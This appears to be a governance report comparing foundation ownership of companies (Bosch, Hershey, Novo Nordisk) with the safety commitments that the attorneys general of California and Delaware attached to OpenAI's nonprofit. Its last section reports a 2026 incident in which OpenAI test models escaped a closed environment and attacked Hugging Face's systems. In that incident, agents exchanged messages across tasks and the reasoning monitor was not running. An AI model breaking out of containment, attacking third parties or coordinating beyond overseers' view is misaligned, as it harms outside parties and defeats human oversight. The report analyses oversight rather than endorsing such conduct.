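Many German companies have copied the basic idea, which lawyers call a double foundation. In the classic version, a charitable foundation holds most of the capital and a family foundation holds most of the votes. The Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland, is closer to Bosch, with a charitable GmbH holding nearly all of the capital and a separate partnership holding the votes. The car parts maker Mahle also has a charitable GmbH that holds capital without the votes.

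Supporters argue that this design keeps a company independent and lets it plan for decades. *Bosch*, on the advocacy site stewards.gr, credits it with preserving the founder's innovative strength and social commitment. Separating the votes from the profits also helps protect the company from a sale, because few buyers would want the Stiftung's shares without any votes, or pay much for the Industrietreuhand's votes without a share of the profits. In 2009 Bosch made an operating loss of €1.2 billion but drew on its reserves to pay the Stiftung a dividend of €66.9 million, slightly more than the year before. Bosch has clearly been able to take a long view, though one company's success can't show that the structure caused it.

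The charity has to accept whatever dividend others decide to pay. Bosch paid out €186 million for 2024, about 14% of the group's after-tax profit. The Stiftung's 92% of the capital corresponded to roughly €46 billion of equity in the group's accounts, so its dividend in 2025 was a return of less than 0.4%. Kögel and Berg cite a legal critic who calls the income of such charities "extremely modest", but they reply that low payouts don't endanger a charity's tax status, because the charity has no influence over how the company uses its profits. That answers the tax question, but the same lack of influence means the charity can't make the company pay more for hospitals and schools.

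An outside enforcer might not have improved matters. Delaware's 1980 duPont settlement set a minimum payout of 3%. If the Stiftung had a right to the same rate, its €46 billion stake would have to yield about €1.4 billion a year, more than the whole group earned in 2024. Bosch would have had to cut investment, borrow or sell assets to pay that much. The dividend has also been rising, and the Stiftung expected to receive €258 million in 2026.

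Ordinary German foundation supervision would probably have changed little in most years, since an authority can't overrule a lawful business decision. It would matter more if the partners disregarded the founder's instructions, for example by agreeing to sell the company to a competitor. An authority that supervised the Industrietreuhand as a foundation could then object and, in a serious case, remove those responsible. As things stand, the founder's descendants are the only other shareholders with votes. They could challenge an unlawful shareholder resolution in court, but as private owners they would have no duty to sue on the public's behalf.

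## Do foundation regulators police the operating decisions of controlled companies?

Foundation regulators rarely, if ever, police operating decisions. In the best-documented American, Danish and German cases, regulators dealt with board members' pay, conflicts of interest, charitable spending, changes to charters and one sale of control. None ordered a controlled company to keep a plant open, change a product or test it more thoroughly. A Pennsylvania judge came closest in 2002, when he blocked the sale of Hershey partly to protect factory jobs, but his order bound the trustees, not the company.

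A regulator can still affect a business indirectly, because it supervises the people who choose the company's directors. How much influence it has depends mainly on the foundation's charter and on how closely the foundation's board is legally expected to monitor the company.

### What regulators have acted on

The Danish Business Authority (Erhvervsstyrelsen)'s published decisions mostly concern private benefit and record-keeping. Erhvervsstyrelsen (2017) examined one foundation's grants and its dealings with its founder between 2014 and 2016, looking for grants, loans and fees that broke the law or the charter. The decision's title refers to removing board members and to their liability for damages. In Erhvervsstyrelsen's *Uafhængighed i [Fond 1] og [Fond 2]* (2021) ("Independence in Foundation 1 and Foundation 2"), the authority found that two boards were not independent, because all their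 members also made up the board of the only body that received the foundations' grants.

In November 2022, for example, Erhvervsstyrelsen asked the board of Emilie og Peter Lunds Fond how it had checked that its administration agreements were on market terms, and requested proof that it had approved or considered the fees for the past five years. The board replied in March 2023 that it had discussed the fees when it approved the accounts, but had not recorded this in its minutes (Erhvervsstyrelsen 2024). An official could ask these questions without knowing anything about a business the foundation owned.

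Katrine Winding, the authority's director, told Læssø and Hyllegaard that it seldom finds problems at the largest foundations. Most problems arise at small ones, where the same lawyer may be both manager and board member. About 80% of the authority's work on foundations begins with an application or question from a foundation.

American charity offices also spend much of their time on missing money. In one case from NASCO's latest annual report, California's attorney general sued people accused of diverting at least $3.8 million from charity stands at sports stadiums. In another, Oregon's attorney general sued the leader of a disaster relief charity over nearly $837,000.

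The table compares six types of decision. "Acted" means a regulator has used its powers or obtained an agreement, and "could act" means the law gives it a way to intervene.

| Decision | United States, mainly Pennsylvania | Denmark | Germany, mainly Baden-Württemberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of control | Acted: obtained the 2002 order against Hershey's trustees | Could act: must consent if the sale endangers the foundation or its ability to follow its charter | Could act: if the sale breaks the charter or goes against the founder's intent |
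| Board members' pay and conflicts | Acted: Hershey agreements of 2013 and 2016 | Acted: decisions of 2017 and 2021, and the Lund case | Could act: can object, sue or remove members |
| Grants and charitable spending | Acted: Delaware's suits over the duPont trust | Acted: 2017 decision | Could act: if the spending breaks the charter |
| Choice of company directors | Acted in part: limited trustees' seats on Hershey's board | Could act: only if the foundation's vote breaks the law or charter | Could act: only if the foundation's vote breaks the law or charter |
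| Company strategy | No power over the company; could challenge trustees who neglect their stake | No power over the company; could order a foundation's board to follow its charter | No power over the company; could order a foundation's board to follow its charter |
| Product and safety decisions | No power over the company; could act against trustees who breach their own duties | No power over the company; could act if the foundation's board breaches its charter | No power over the company; could act if the foundation's board breaches its charter |

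The ministers who run the Carl Zeiss foundation have more say than the table suggests, but they have it as members of its governing body, not as regulators.

### Plant closures, cocoa, recipes and diesel engines

Companies owned by foundations have had many disputes about jobs, products and suppliers. The authorities that enforce labour, food and environmental law usually have a much clearer legal role in these disputes than foundation regulators do.

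Pennsylvania's Act 133 did not cover Hershey's 2007 assembly-line closures because they left the trust in control of the company. Federal law requires large employers to give workers and state and local officials 60 days' notice of a plant closing, but the officials cannot block it.

Claims about child labour on cocoa farms have gone to the ordinary courts. In 2021 eight Malians sued Hershey and other chocolate and cocoa companies in Washington under a federal anti-trafficking law, saying that traffickers had forced them to work on farms in Ivory Coast as children. The courts dismissed the case. An attorney general would have a weak basis for a similar case against Hershey's trustees, because the trust's purpose is to run a school in Pennsylvania. However, the state argued in 2002 that trustees may not use charitable property in ways that injure the public, and this untested argument could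 conceivably extend to cocoa farms.

Reese's brings in roughly a quarter of Hershey's sales. In 2026 Brad Reese, a grandson of the inventor of Reese's peanut butter cups, accused the company of cheapening the product. *‘You can’t trust the Reese’s logo’* (Gioino, 2026) reported that Hershey had admitted changing the coating on some Reese's products and planned to change it back in 2027. Brad Reese called the plan a stall, while a cousin who speaks for the rest of the family wanted him to stop. The Food and Drug Administration defines what companies may sell as milk chocolate, so it would be the obvious authority on a misleading label. The attorney general's charity staff have no say over recipes, even though a serious loss of customers would reduce the school's income.

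Novo Nordisk's 9,000 job cuts in 2025 came under different rules in each country. In Denmark, an employer planning mass redundancies must negotiate with its employees and notify a regional labour market council, but it does not need the Danish Business Authority's consent. The foundation's chair supported the restructuring, so to intervene, the authority would have had to show that backing the cuts broke the foundation's charter. That would have been very difficult, because under the charter, the foundation is meant to give the company a stable basis, and the charter does not mention jobs.

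Bosch has faced larger penalties. In 2019 Stuttgart's public prosecutors fined it €90 million for negligent supervision, after it had supplied carmakers with engine controls whose software included illegal emissions settings. The same year, Bosch settled with attorneys general from most American states for about $99 million under consumer protection and environmental laws. It negotiates job cuts, such as the 13,000 it announced in September 2025, with works councils and the metalworkers' union. Bosch has no foundation regulator, so its case can't show whether one would have stayed out of these matters.

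Outsiders could easily miss a quiet intervention in any of these disputes. The Danish authority supervises mostly through dialogue and removes foundations' names from some of its published decisions. NASCO describes its report as a sample. An official could call a trustee about a factory and leave no public record. A formal order that changed how Hershey or Novo Nordisk ran its business would be much harder to hide, because both companies must tell investors about major developments.

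### Why regulators hold back

A controlled company is a separate legal person, with its own directors and its own obligations under food, drug, labour and environmental law, so a foundation regulator has good reason not to give orders to a factory manager. But the regulator can still ask how the foundation used its votes. Investigators appointed by the Danish authority can demand information about a foundation's whole group of companies. The Pennsylvania judge considered what a buyer might do to Hershey's plants before he restrained the trustees.

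Foundation boards also have wide discretion. If a regulator could replace every decision it disliked, the founder's chosen board would have little purpose, and nobody would know whom to blame for a failure. Discretion gives a board much more protection when it has considered a question honestly and with adequate information than when it never considered the question. For example, if a foundation's board received repeated warnings about a dangerous product and never discussed them, the regulator could object to this neglect without deciding whether the product should stay on sale.

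The most important restraint on foundation regulators in Denmark and Germany is that they can review only legality. Hansmann and Thomsen (2018), in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, write that the Danish regulator cannot intervene in business decisions. It can replace a foundation's board members only for gross violations, which do not include inefficient management or low profits. They knew of only one recent removal case, involving a foundation created to evade creditors, though the authority's 2017 decision also dealt with removal.

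However, a board's legal duties depend partly on its charter, and many Danish charters name the business itself as a purpose. Hansmann and Thomsen give the Hempel Foundation as a typical example. The foundation's purpose is to secure the continuation and development of the Hempel companies "on a sound business and economic basis". It supports charitable causes from its profits only to the extent that it has fulfilled that purpose.

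In an answer published by Folketinget, the Danish parliament, the authority said that a board must promote a foundation's business and grant-making purposes as well as possible. A board that let the Hempel companies decline through neglect could therefore breach the foundation's charter, and the authority would have to examine the business to find out. It would still struggle to prove a breach in most cases, because a "sound" basis is as open to interpretation as the "stable basis" in the Novo Nordisk Foundation's charter.

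A shortage of staff and expertise explains less of the restraint. American charity offices are small, but Winding told Læssø and Hyllegaard that she did not feel she should hire twice as many people to supervise Danish foundations. Food, drug and vehicle regulators already employ product safety specialists. A foundation regulator could hire them too, but that would give it no power over the company. Extra staff would be more useful for noticing when a foundation's board had stopped paying attention.

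Weak sanctions may matter more than staff numbers. Jakob Nielsen, editor of the Danish news outlet Altinget, told Læssø and Hyllegaard that even harsh criticism from the authority seldom leads to more than a warning. They argue that the authority still has influence because foundations depend on public trust. That is plausible for a small foundation with a minor conflict of interest. But the Novo Nordisk Foundation kept its chair in charge of both the foundation and the company despite public criticism, so a powerful foundation may accept some damage to its reputation.

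### The duty to watch a controlled company

English trust law expects more from a trustee who controls a company than from one with a small stake. In the leading case, *Bartlett v Barclays Bank Trust Co* (1980), the bank held about 99% of the shares in a family's property company as trustee. It left the business to the directors, who lost a great deal of money on a speculative development. The court held the bank liable for failing to prevent this, as the lawyers Stanley and Lowe explain.

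The judge asked how a prudent business person would have used a controlling stake. According to the summary of the test in Wills & Trusts Law Reports' *Gestrust SA v Sixteen Defendants* (2018), trustees must act if they learn that a company's affairs are not being conducted properly, or learn something that should prompt questions. They might first ask the directors for an explanation, then use their votes to replace them if the answers are poor. Liu's *When do trustees have a duty to act* (2026) says that trustees with control cannot "stand idly by" and that their duty can include intervening in the company's affairs.

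The judge in *Bartlett v Barclays Bank Trust Co Ltd (Nos 1 and 2)* (1980), reported by ICLR, also held that a company specialising in managing trusts owes a higher duty than an ordinary trustee. Hershey Trust Company is that kind of trustee, although an English decision does not bind a Pennsylvania court.

American trust law has similar principles. Most states have adopted some version of the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that requires trustees to vote their shares in the beneficiaries' best interests. If a trust owns an entire company, the trustees must also choose directors who will manage it in those interests. Philea (2026), an association of philanthropic organisations, describes a European model law for foundations that own businesses. It would also require foundation boards to oversee their subsidiary companies. Countries can adopt all or part of it and choose their own form of supervision.

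These duties may give a regulator an indirect way to influence operating decisions. The trustees have to watch the company, and the regulator can act if they don't. Suppose Hershey's trustees learned that a factory had repeatedly failed hygiene inspections, did nothing, and then received a smaller dividend after a costly recall. The attorney general could argue that their neglect had cost the school money. If the factory stayed profitable and nobody recalled its products, this argument would be much weaker, even if customers were at risk.

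In *Bartlett*, the bank had to compensate the beneficiaries for a financial loss, and a school or hospital that depends on dividends would usually suffer the same kind of loss. A duty to protect a shareholding's value can therefore support safety when accidents are expensive for the company, but it may conflict with safety when precautions cost more than the company expects to lose from accidents. A regulator would have a stronger case if the charter made the safe conduct of the business part of the foundation's purpose.

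Founders can also write the duty out of a trust with what lawyers call anti-*Bartlett* clauses. Walkers' *Anti-Bartlett provisions and the trustees duty when selling trust held real estate* (2026) discusses these clauses in private trusts that hold property through companies. According to the law firm Ogier, Hong Kong's highest court confirmed in 2019 that they effectively exempt trustees from liability for losses in an underlying company's transactions, unless the trustees become aware of actual dishonesty. Such a clause in a charitable trust would remove much of a regulator's leverage if a court was willing to enforce it against the public's representative.

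### How close should a foundation's board be to the company?

A regulator that wanted closer control might encourage a foundation's board members to join the company's board. But research by Hansmann and Thomsen, published in its final version in the *Journal of Legal Analysis* in 2021, suggests that too much overlap is associated with lower profits. They studied 110 Danish companies between 2003 and 2008, in each of which a foundation held more than half the votes. An earlier version of the paper, *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, called the separation between a foundation's board and the company's managers "managerial distance."

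The 2018 version measures this separation with an index that gives a company one point for each of these features:

- No more than two members of the foundation's board also sit on the company's board.
- Outside investors own some of the company, and its shares are not publicly traded.
- Outside investors own some of the company, and its shares are publicly traded.
- The foundation owns more than one company.
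- The foundation and the company have different addresses.
- The foundation's charter includes a general charitable purpose.

The maximum score is five, because a company's outside shares cannot be both privately held and publicly traded. Hansmann and Thomsen expected a higher score to help the foundation's directors judge the company as an owner would, instead of adopting its managers' point of view.

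Each extra point was associated with a return on assets about 1.1 percentage points higher, after adjusting for company size, age, industry and year. For a company with assets of 1 billion kroner, that is about 11 million kroner more a year in profit before interest and tax. The difference is large relative to the average return of about 5%. Companies that shared at most two board members with their foundation earned a 6.4% return, compared with 3.8% for the rest, but this comparison doesn't adjust for other differences between them.

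Returns were highest where some of the foundation's board members, but no more than a quarter, also sat on the company's board, and lower where the two boards were completely separate. On an average foundation board of six, that overlap would be one or two people. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that it keeps the foundation informed while leaving its board independent.

Companies with more distant foundations also changed their chief executives more often. The odds of a change in a given year were about 1.6 times as high for each extra point on the index, and there was some evidence that the link was stronger when profits were low. The data did not distinguish dismissals from retirements, but the pattern fits the idea that a board with some distance finds it easier to replace a weak manager.

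It is less clear that distance causes higher profits. Profits may instead lead to distance, because a profitable company may find it easier to attract outside investors or pay for a separate foundation office. Hansmann and Thomsen tested this with data from 1998 and found that a company's index score that year predicted its profits in 2003–2008, whereas its 1998 profits did not. But when they looked only at changes within each company over time, the link was far from statistically significant. Scores changed little during the study, which limited what this test could detect. The results therefore show a substantial difference between companies but are weaker evidence of what would happen if a regulator made one company change its board.

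After a 1988 law let Danish savings banks become companies controlled by foundations, more than half of each foundation's board also had to sit on the bank's board. Of the 17 savings banks that converted, only six survived to 2009. Some failed in the financial crisis after taking excessive risks, and critics partly blamed poor monitoring by the foundations. In 2011 parliament reversed the rule and barred members of a bank's board from making up a majority of the foundation's board. The crisis hurt banks with many kinds of owner, so these failures don't prove that the overlap was responsible, but they do show that it didn't guarantee effective oversight.

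This research supports regulating how a foundation's board is organised more than intervening directly in the company's decisions. A regulator could limit how many directors the foundation and the company share, and check that the foundation receives regular information and is prepared to replace the company's board. It could do much of this without deciding which products the company should sell.

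Hansmann and Thomsen, however, measured profits, not safety. They designed their index to capture how strongly a foundation's board focuses on the company's performance, "and especially its profitability". A board with that focus might notice falling sales quickly and still overlook a safety problem that had not yet cost any money. If a regulator wanted the foundation to guard against such problems, it would also have to ensure that the board received safety reports as regularly as financial ones, from people whose jobs did not depend on the company's managers.

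## What safety duties did the attorneys general attach to OpenAI's foundation?

The attorneys general of California and Delaware had OpenAI's foundation keep control of the company and keep a committee that can halt the release of a model. They also had OpenAI adopt a rule that the company's directors must ignore profit when deciding safety and security questions. These terms come closer to governing operating decisions than any regulator's settlement or order in the Hershey, Novo Nordisk or German cases. But most of the terms give the foundation's directors a power without specifying when they must use it, and nearly all of those directors also sit on the company's board.

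### How the nonprofit came to control a public benefit corporation

In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless the company became a more conventional business, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*. That December it proposed a public benefit corporation that would run the business without the nonprofit's oversight, while the nonprofit made charitable grants. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had already opened a review. She and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to change the plan, and in May 2025 it announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025. Jennings had authority to act because her office represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department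 of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California also supervises out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets there, which gave Bonta his authority.

### Two documents without a penalty clause

Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding (MOU) with the nonprofit on 27 October. Jennings issued a statement of no objection the next day, on condition that OpenAI made largely the same commitments. Together they obtained 20 concessions, according to the *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the restructuring. One of the campaign's organisers used to work at OpenAI.

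The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) has only two parties, the attorney general and the nonprofit. Where it lists the company's commitments, the nonprofit is in effect promising to make its subsidiary carry them out. A lawyer from OpenAI OpCo, one of the nonprofit's subsidiaries, signed for the nonprofit.

The MOU sets no fines and no procedure for correcting a breach. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Bonta reserved all his rights and relied on the accuracy of what OpenAI had told him, so he could still bring an ordinary charity case. Jennings also reserved the right to go to court, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*. A judge could fairly easily order OpenAI to publish a missing report, but undoing the restructuring would be much harder once new investors had bought shares.

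| Commitment | Who must act | For whom | What the MOU provides if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the power to appoint and remove company directors | Foundation | Attorneys general, on behalf of the public | Nothing specific |
| Consider only the mission on safety and security | Company's directors | The company, under its certificate of incorporation | Nothing specific |
| Give the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) an approval right | Company | Foundation, by contract | Nothing specific |
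| Have a second director who sits only on the foundation's board | Foundation | Attorneys general | Nothing specific |
| Supply staff, technology and other support | Company | Foundation, by contract | The foundation's board settles any disagreement |
| Publish a report on the mission at least once a year | Company | The public | Nothing specific |
| Meet the attorney general's office regularly | Foundation and company | Attorneys general | Nothing specific |
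| Give 21 days' notice of major changes | Foundation | Attorneys general | An incomplete notice does not count as filed |

Both sides must agree to end the MOU, so OpenAI cannot withdraw on its own. But a later attorney general could agree to weaker terms, as Pennsylvania's did with Hershey's trustees in 2003.

### Class N shares

The foundation's Class N shares give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them, but so can shareholders. Not For Private Gain found that the company's certificate of incorporation lets shareholders remove a director by a two-thirds vote, though those other than the foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If that means two thirds of all ordinary shares, the other shareholders, who held 74% in October 2025, would have needed about 90% of their shares to vote together. They could not have succeeded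 without Microsoft's 27%. Even if they had removed a director, the foundation would have chosen the replacement.

The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell material assets or issue more Class N shares. It also needs approval to create other shares that vote on directors, except for some Class B shares.

Bracy and Aguilar (2026) pointed out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the foundation could sell its entire 26% of the ordinary equity and still choose the board. Hershey's trust, by contrast, would lose its extra votes if its stake fell below 15% of the shares.

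The MOU also leaves the foundation's board free to give up the Class N shares. The foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a material reduction in the Class N rights. California also gets notice if either headquarters is going to leave the state. The attorney general can hire experts to review the plan at the foundation's expense, but cannot veto it and would have to ask a judge to stop it. Hershey's trustees and the Novo Nordisk Foundation face stricter conditions before they can give up control.

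### What directors may consider

OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues, and not shareholders' interests, which they would usually balance against it. At the $852 billion valuation that Fortune (2026) reported in June, a delay that cut the company's value by 1% would cost shareholders about $8.5 billion. Directors would have to ignore that loss if the delay was for safety, but they could consider a similar loss when choosing a subscription price.

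A director could still present commercial arguments as arguments about the mission. The OpenAI Charter, a public statement rather than a legal charter, lists technical leadership among its principles. A director might argue in good faith that a long delay would let a less careful competitor get ahead. The foundation also funds its grants from its stake in the company, so a higher share price arguably serves the mission too. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the foundation's warrant, which pays out only if the share price rises more than tenfold, gives it another reason to favour speed.

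However, the same OpenAI Charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. The MOU requires the company to publish the Charter and describes it as the principles the company will use to carry out its mission. But the company's certificate of incorporation does not include the commitment to stop and assist, so that commitment is much harder to enforce.

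In the MOU, OpenAI promised only to put the mission-only rule in the certificate, and it did. If the company's directors secretly weighed revenue against safety, they would break that rule, but OpenAI could argue that it had kept its promise to California by adopting the rule. The foundation could then replace those directors. If it did nothing, an attorney general could argue that the foundation's directors had breached their duties of loyalty and care. According to the MOU, they owe those duties to the nonprofit, its mission and the public.

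The wording of the mission also matters because directors may consider nothing else. The Delaware Department of Justice describes the mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of the technology, but OpenAI's usual one-sentence version does not mention safety. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, told Fortune (2026) that changes to OpenAI's mission statement showed it was putting profits ahead of safety. His comment may overstate the legal effect of those changes, because the MOU relies on the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, not on shorter summaries.

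### The committee that can halt a release

The SSC, a committee of the foundation's board, oversees safety and security practices across OpenAI, both in developing models and in deploying them. The company must also sign a contract that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security.

The SSC can require OpenAI to reduce a risk or halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own standards. For example, if OpenAI's rules allowed the release of any model that scored below a certain level on a test of hacking ability, the SSC could still stop such a model because its members thought the test was too easy to pass.

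The MOU does not specify when the SSC must use this power. It does not require the SSC to review every model, write down its reasons or tell the attorney general what it decided. A member who allowed a dangerous model to be released could breach the general duty of care, but an attorney general would have to prove that the decision was careless or disloyal, not just wrong.

It is also unclear whether the SSC can stop the company from training a model or using it internally. Its oversight covers development, so it could plausibly demand changes to a training run. But the strongest measure the MOU names is halting a release, which would come too late if a model caused harm during testing.

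The foundation can reduce the SSC's authority as long as it tells the attorney general in advance. The MOU sets no minimum period for this notice, and the 21-day rule does not cover it. The foundation must pay for experts to help the attorney general review a change of control, but not a model release. An attorney general who doubted a model's safety would have to find the money and expertise elsewhere.

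### Two boards with mostly the same people

The SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, cannot sit on the company's board. He can attend all its meetings as an observer and receives everything its directors regularly receive, plus anything else they are given on safety and security. In October 2025 the foundation's other seven directors, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also sat on the company's board. OpenAI said it designed the boards this way "to avoid fragmented governance". The overlap is useful because the foundation's directors know what the company is doing and the two boards are unlikely to block each other.

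The overlap between the two boards also means that foundation directors who want to remove the company's board would mostly be voting to remove themselves. Denmark's recommendations on foundation governance advise against so much overlap.

The attorneys general gave the foundation a year to have one more director who did not also sit on the company's board. The foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, in September 2026. That left nine of its eleven directors on both boards, according to the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of OpenAI's first year under the MOU. Because the requirement sets a minimum number of independent directors rather than a proportion, the foundation can reduce their share of the board by adding directors who serve on both.

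The SSC's other members can also be company directors. OpenAI had named four members before the restructuring, so everyone but Kolter would have served on both boards. The MOU does not give Kolter a veto, so the others could outvote him. When they act as SSC members, they may consider only the mission, so they have to disregard what they know about the company's finances from serving as directors.

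Two further safeguards rely on the company. Most of its directors must be independent, but its board decides who qualifies. Directors on both boards must also take annual training from the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers on putting the mission ahead of private interests.

### Resources, reports and meetings

The company must give the foundation, free of charge, the staff, research, models and other support that it reasonably needs for the mission. If the two disagree, the foundation's board decides. This is the strongest enforcement provision in the MOU because the foundation doesn't have to go to court to get its way. But the foundation's board has to request the support first, and most of its members also sit on the company's board.

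The *OpenAI Report Card* reads the MOU as requiring the foundation to staff and resource the SSC properly, but the clause is weaker than that. It covers the foundation's needs in general and does not mention the SSC, so the foundation could spend all the support on grant-making without clearly breaking the clause.

The annual report must show the company's progress towards its mission. Delaware does not otherwise require public benefit corporations to publish such reports. However, the MOU does not require the report to cover safety incidents or the SSC's decisions, and nobody has to audit it.

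Members of the foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet California Attorney General Bonta's office twice a year, and senior company staff every quarter. The clause does not mention the SSC, which can halt a release, so the office has no guaranteed meeting with that committee's members.

### What counts as "safety and security"?

The mission-only rule and the SSC's approval right both depend on the phrase "safety and security", which the MOU does not define. Bracy reports that the company's certificate of incorporation doesn't define it either. A definition may be in the contract between the company and the foundation, or in a September 2024 board resolution that sets out the SSC's authority. The attorney general was to receive the contract, but neither document was public by September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026).

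Testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons is clearly a safety matter. A contract with the Pentagon, a smaller budget for safety research or a chatbot designed to be a teenager's companion is harder to classify. OpenAI also promised to keep reducing risks to teenagers, which suggests that the companion chatbot might count as a safety matter, but that clause sets no standard.

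Whoever classifies a decision as business or safety determines how much freedom the company has. If managers treat the Pentagon contract as ordinary business, directors can weigh the revenue and the SSC may never see it. If the SSC takes it up, its members can consider only the mission, because that rule covers everything they do as members. The MOU does not specify who decides when there is a disagreement over classification. It also ties the approval right to "current practice" before the restructuring, so outsiders would need to know what that practice was to tell whether OpenAI had abandoned it.

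### What a stock-market listing could change

The MOU does not end the Class N rights if the company lists its shares, and the company could not take them away without the foundation's approval. But the foundation could agree to new terms as part of a listing. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that both the Class N powers and the SSC's contractual rights would survive a listing.

A listing would probably reduce the foundation's share of the ordinary equity, making it slightly easier for other shareholders to remove directors. If new shares made up 10% of the company, a 26% stake would become 23.4%. Other shareholders would then need about 87% of their shares, instead of 90%, to vote together. Pressure on the share price could matter more, because directors who halted a release might see the company lose billions of dollars in value that day and face lawsuits from investors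 who had not understood the mission-only rule.

Listing would also force the company to disclose more. US securities rules generally require companies to file their material contracts, so a listing might make the SSC's contract public. Bracy and Aguilar belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of nonprofits that has asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to make OpenAI explain the risks of its governance to investors. The coalition wants to protect investors as well as the charity, and both would benefit from a definition of "safety and security".

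### A rare safety settlement, or a promise to themselves?

Supporters of the deal can point out that the two charity regulators' settlement covers the release of a product, which no regulator's settlement did in the Hershey or duPont cases. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, said the SSC was meant to have a "pretty active role" under the deal, but that much would depend on its members, according to LAist's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*. Even Not For Private Gain calls the result a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan, which would have given the nonprofit no special say over safety.

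However, the attorneys general mostly preserved an existing power. Under the MOU, the SSC "has and will continue to have" the authority to halt releases, and Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes the terms as largely consistent with the status quo. The nonprofit also lost some earlier rights, including direct control over the business's management and the right to govern artificial general intelligence once OpenAI had built it.

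Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen went further and called the nonprofit's control "illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025)). He overlooks the nonprofit board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023, but that is weak evidence that the control works, since Altman returned within days and most of the directors who had removed him left. Not For Private Gain argues that if the directors on both boards are loyal primarily to the company, their power of appointment would mainly protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

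The overlap matters less for promises that outsiders can check. An attorney general can count the directors on each board or see that a report is missing without relying on anyone's judgement. A decision to release a model is harder to check, because a director who weighed revenue and one who thought only of the mission might vote the same way. Not For Private Gain has urged the attorneys general to require written records of the SSC's reasoning, made at the time of each important decision. Without that requirement, an attorney general who suspected commercial pressure would have to subpoena whatever notes the SSC had chosen to keep.

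## What happened when OpenAI's arrangement was tested in 2026?

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into another company's systems. By September it had not disclosed whether the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the foundation that controls it had any part in the decisions that led to the incident. In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued both OpenAI and the foundation. Bonta supervises the foundation as a charity and had signed a memorandum of understanding (MOU) with it a year earlier, but the laws he cited on the complaint's first page concern unfair business practices and public nuisance.

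### Two delays, revealed in court

The best evidence of how the SSC uses its powers came from a private lawsuit. Elon Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI, accused its leaders of abandoning its charitable purpose. The *Second Amended Complaint Musk v. Altman* (2025) alleges that Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Microsoft were turning "an independent charity committed to safety and transparency" into a for-profit subsidiary of Microsoft. The case was on trial in federal court in California in May 2026.

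Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, testified that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay" of a model. It had also delayed other models by asking for more information before its final review, and Kolter said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), the campaign that opposed the restructuring, quotes this testimony and calls it encouraging.

Kolter's evidence weakens the claim that the nonprofit's control is illusory, because the committee did slow the company down. But the public doesn't know which models he meant, what worried the committee or how long the delays lasted. The committee was already reviewing models before the restructuring, so one or both delays may have come before the MOU. The lack of pushback is also hard to interpret, since the company may respect the committee, or the committee may have asked only for delays the company could easily accept.

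Bret Taylor, who chairs both the foundation's board and the company's, described the foundation's role more narrowly. A lawyer asked him whether the foundation had staff dedicated to AI safety research. Taylor indicated that it did not, and said that the company does the research and "ensures safety" while the foundation is a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain objects that this ignores the foundation's duty to oversee the company. Taylor was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to describe everything the foundation does, but he did leave out oversight, the function that the attorneys general had worked hardest to preserve.

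Musk's suit also raised the question of who may enforce a charity's purpose. American donors generally can't sue a charity just because it has changed course. They need a right of their own, for example because they attached a condition to their gift or because the charity deceived them. Musk filed this version of his complaint in May 2025, five months before the MOU, and he is not a party to it. The outcome of his suit therefore could not settle whether the foundation has kept its promises to California.

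The trial was still useful to anyone trying to judge those promises, because it put the SSC's chair under oath.

### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a closed test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. OpenAI did not realise its models were responsible until after Hugging Face had reported the attack.

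OpenAI's employees had missed or misjudged several warnings. In Not For Private Gain's account, which draws on OpenAI's reports, a team noticed in May that agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages, but the team did not understand what this meant. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to a security test and advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed the tests. OpenAI has acknowledged that its system for monitoring the models' reasoning did not run on these tests.

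These decisions concerned safety and security, where the company's directors may consider only the mission. That rule has little effect if employees settle a safety question without the directors, and there is no public evidence that any of these decisions reached a director. The SSC's clearest power, to halt a release, could not have prevented the damage either, because the models caused it before OpenAI had released them.

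OpenAI's internal rules may have made employees less likely to involve the SSC. The Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, dates from April 2025. OpenAI had promised to review the policy at least once a year, but by September 2026 the framework still did not mention that the SSC belongs to the nonprofit's board or can require the company to reduce a risk. The *OpenAI Report Card* adds that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team shortly before the incident.

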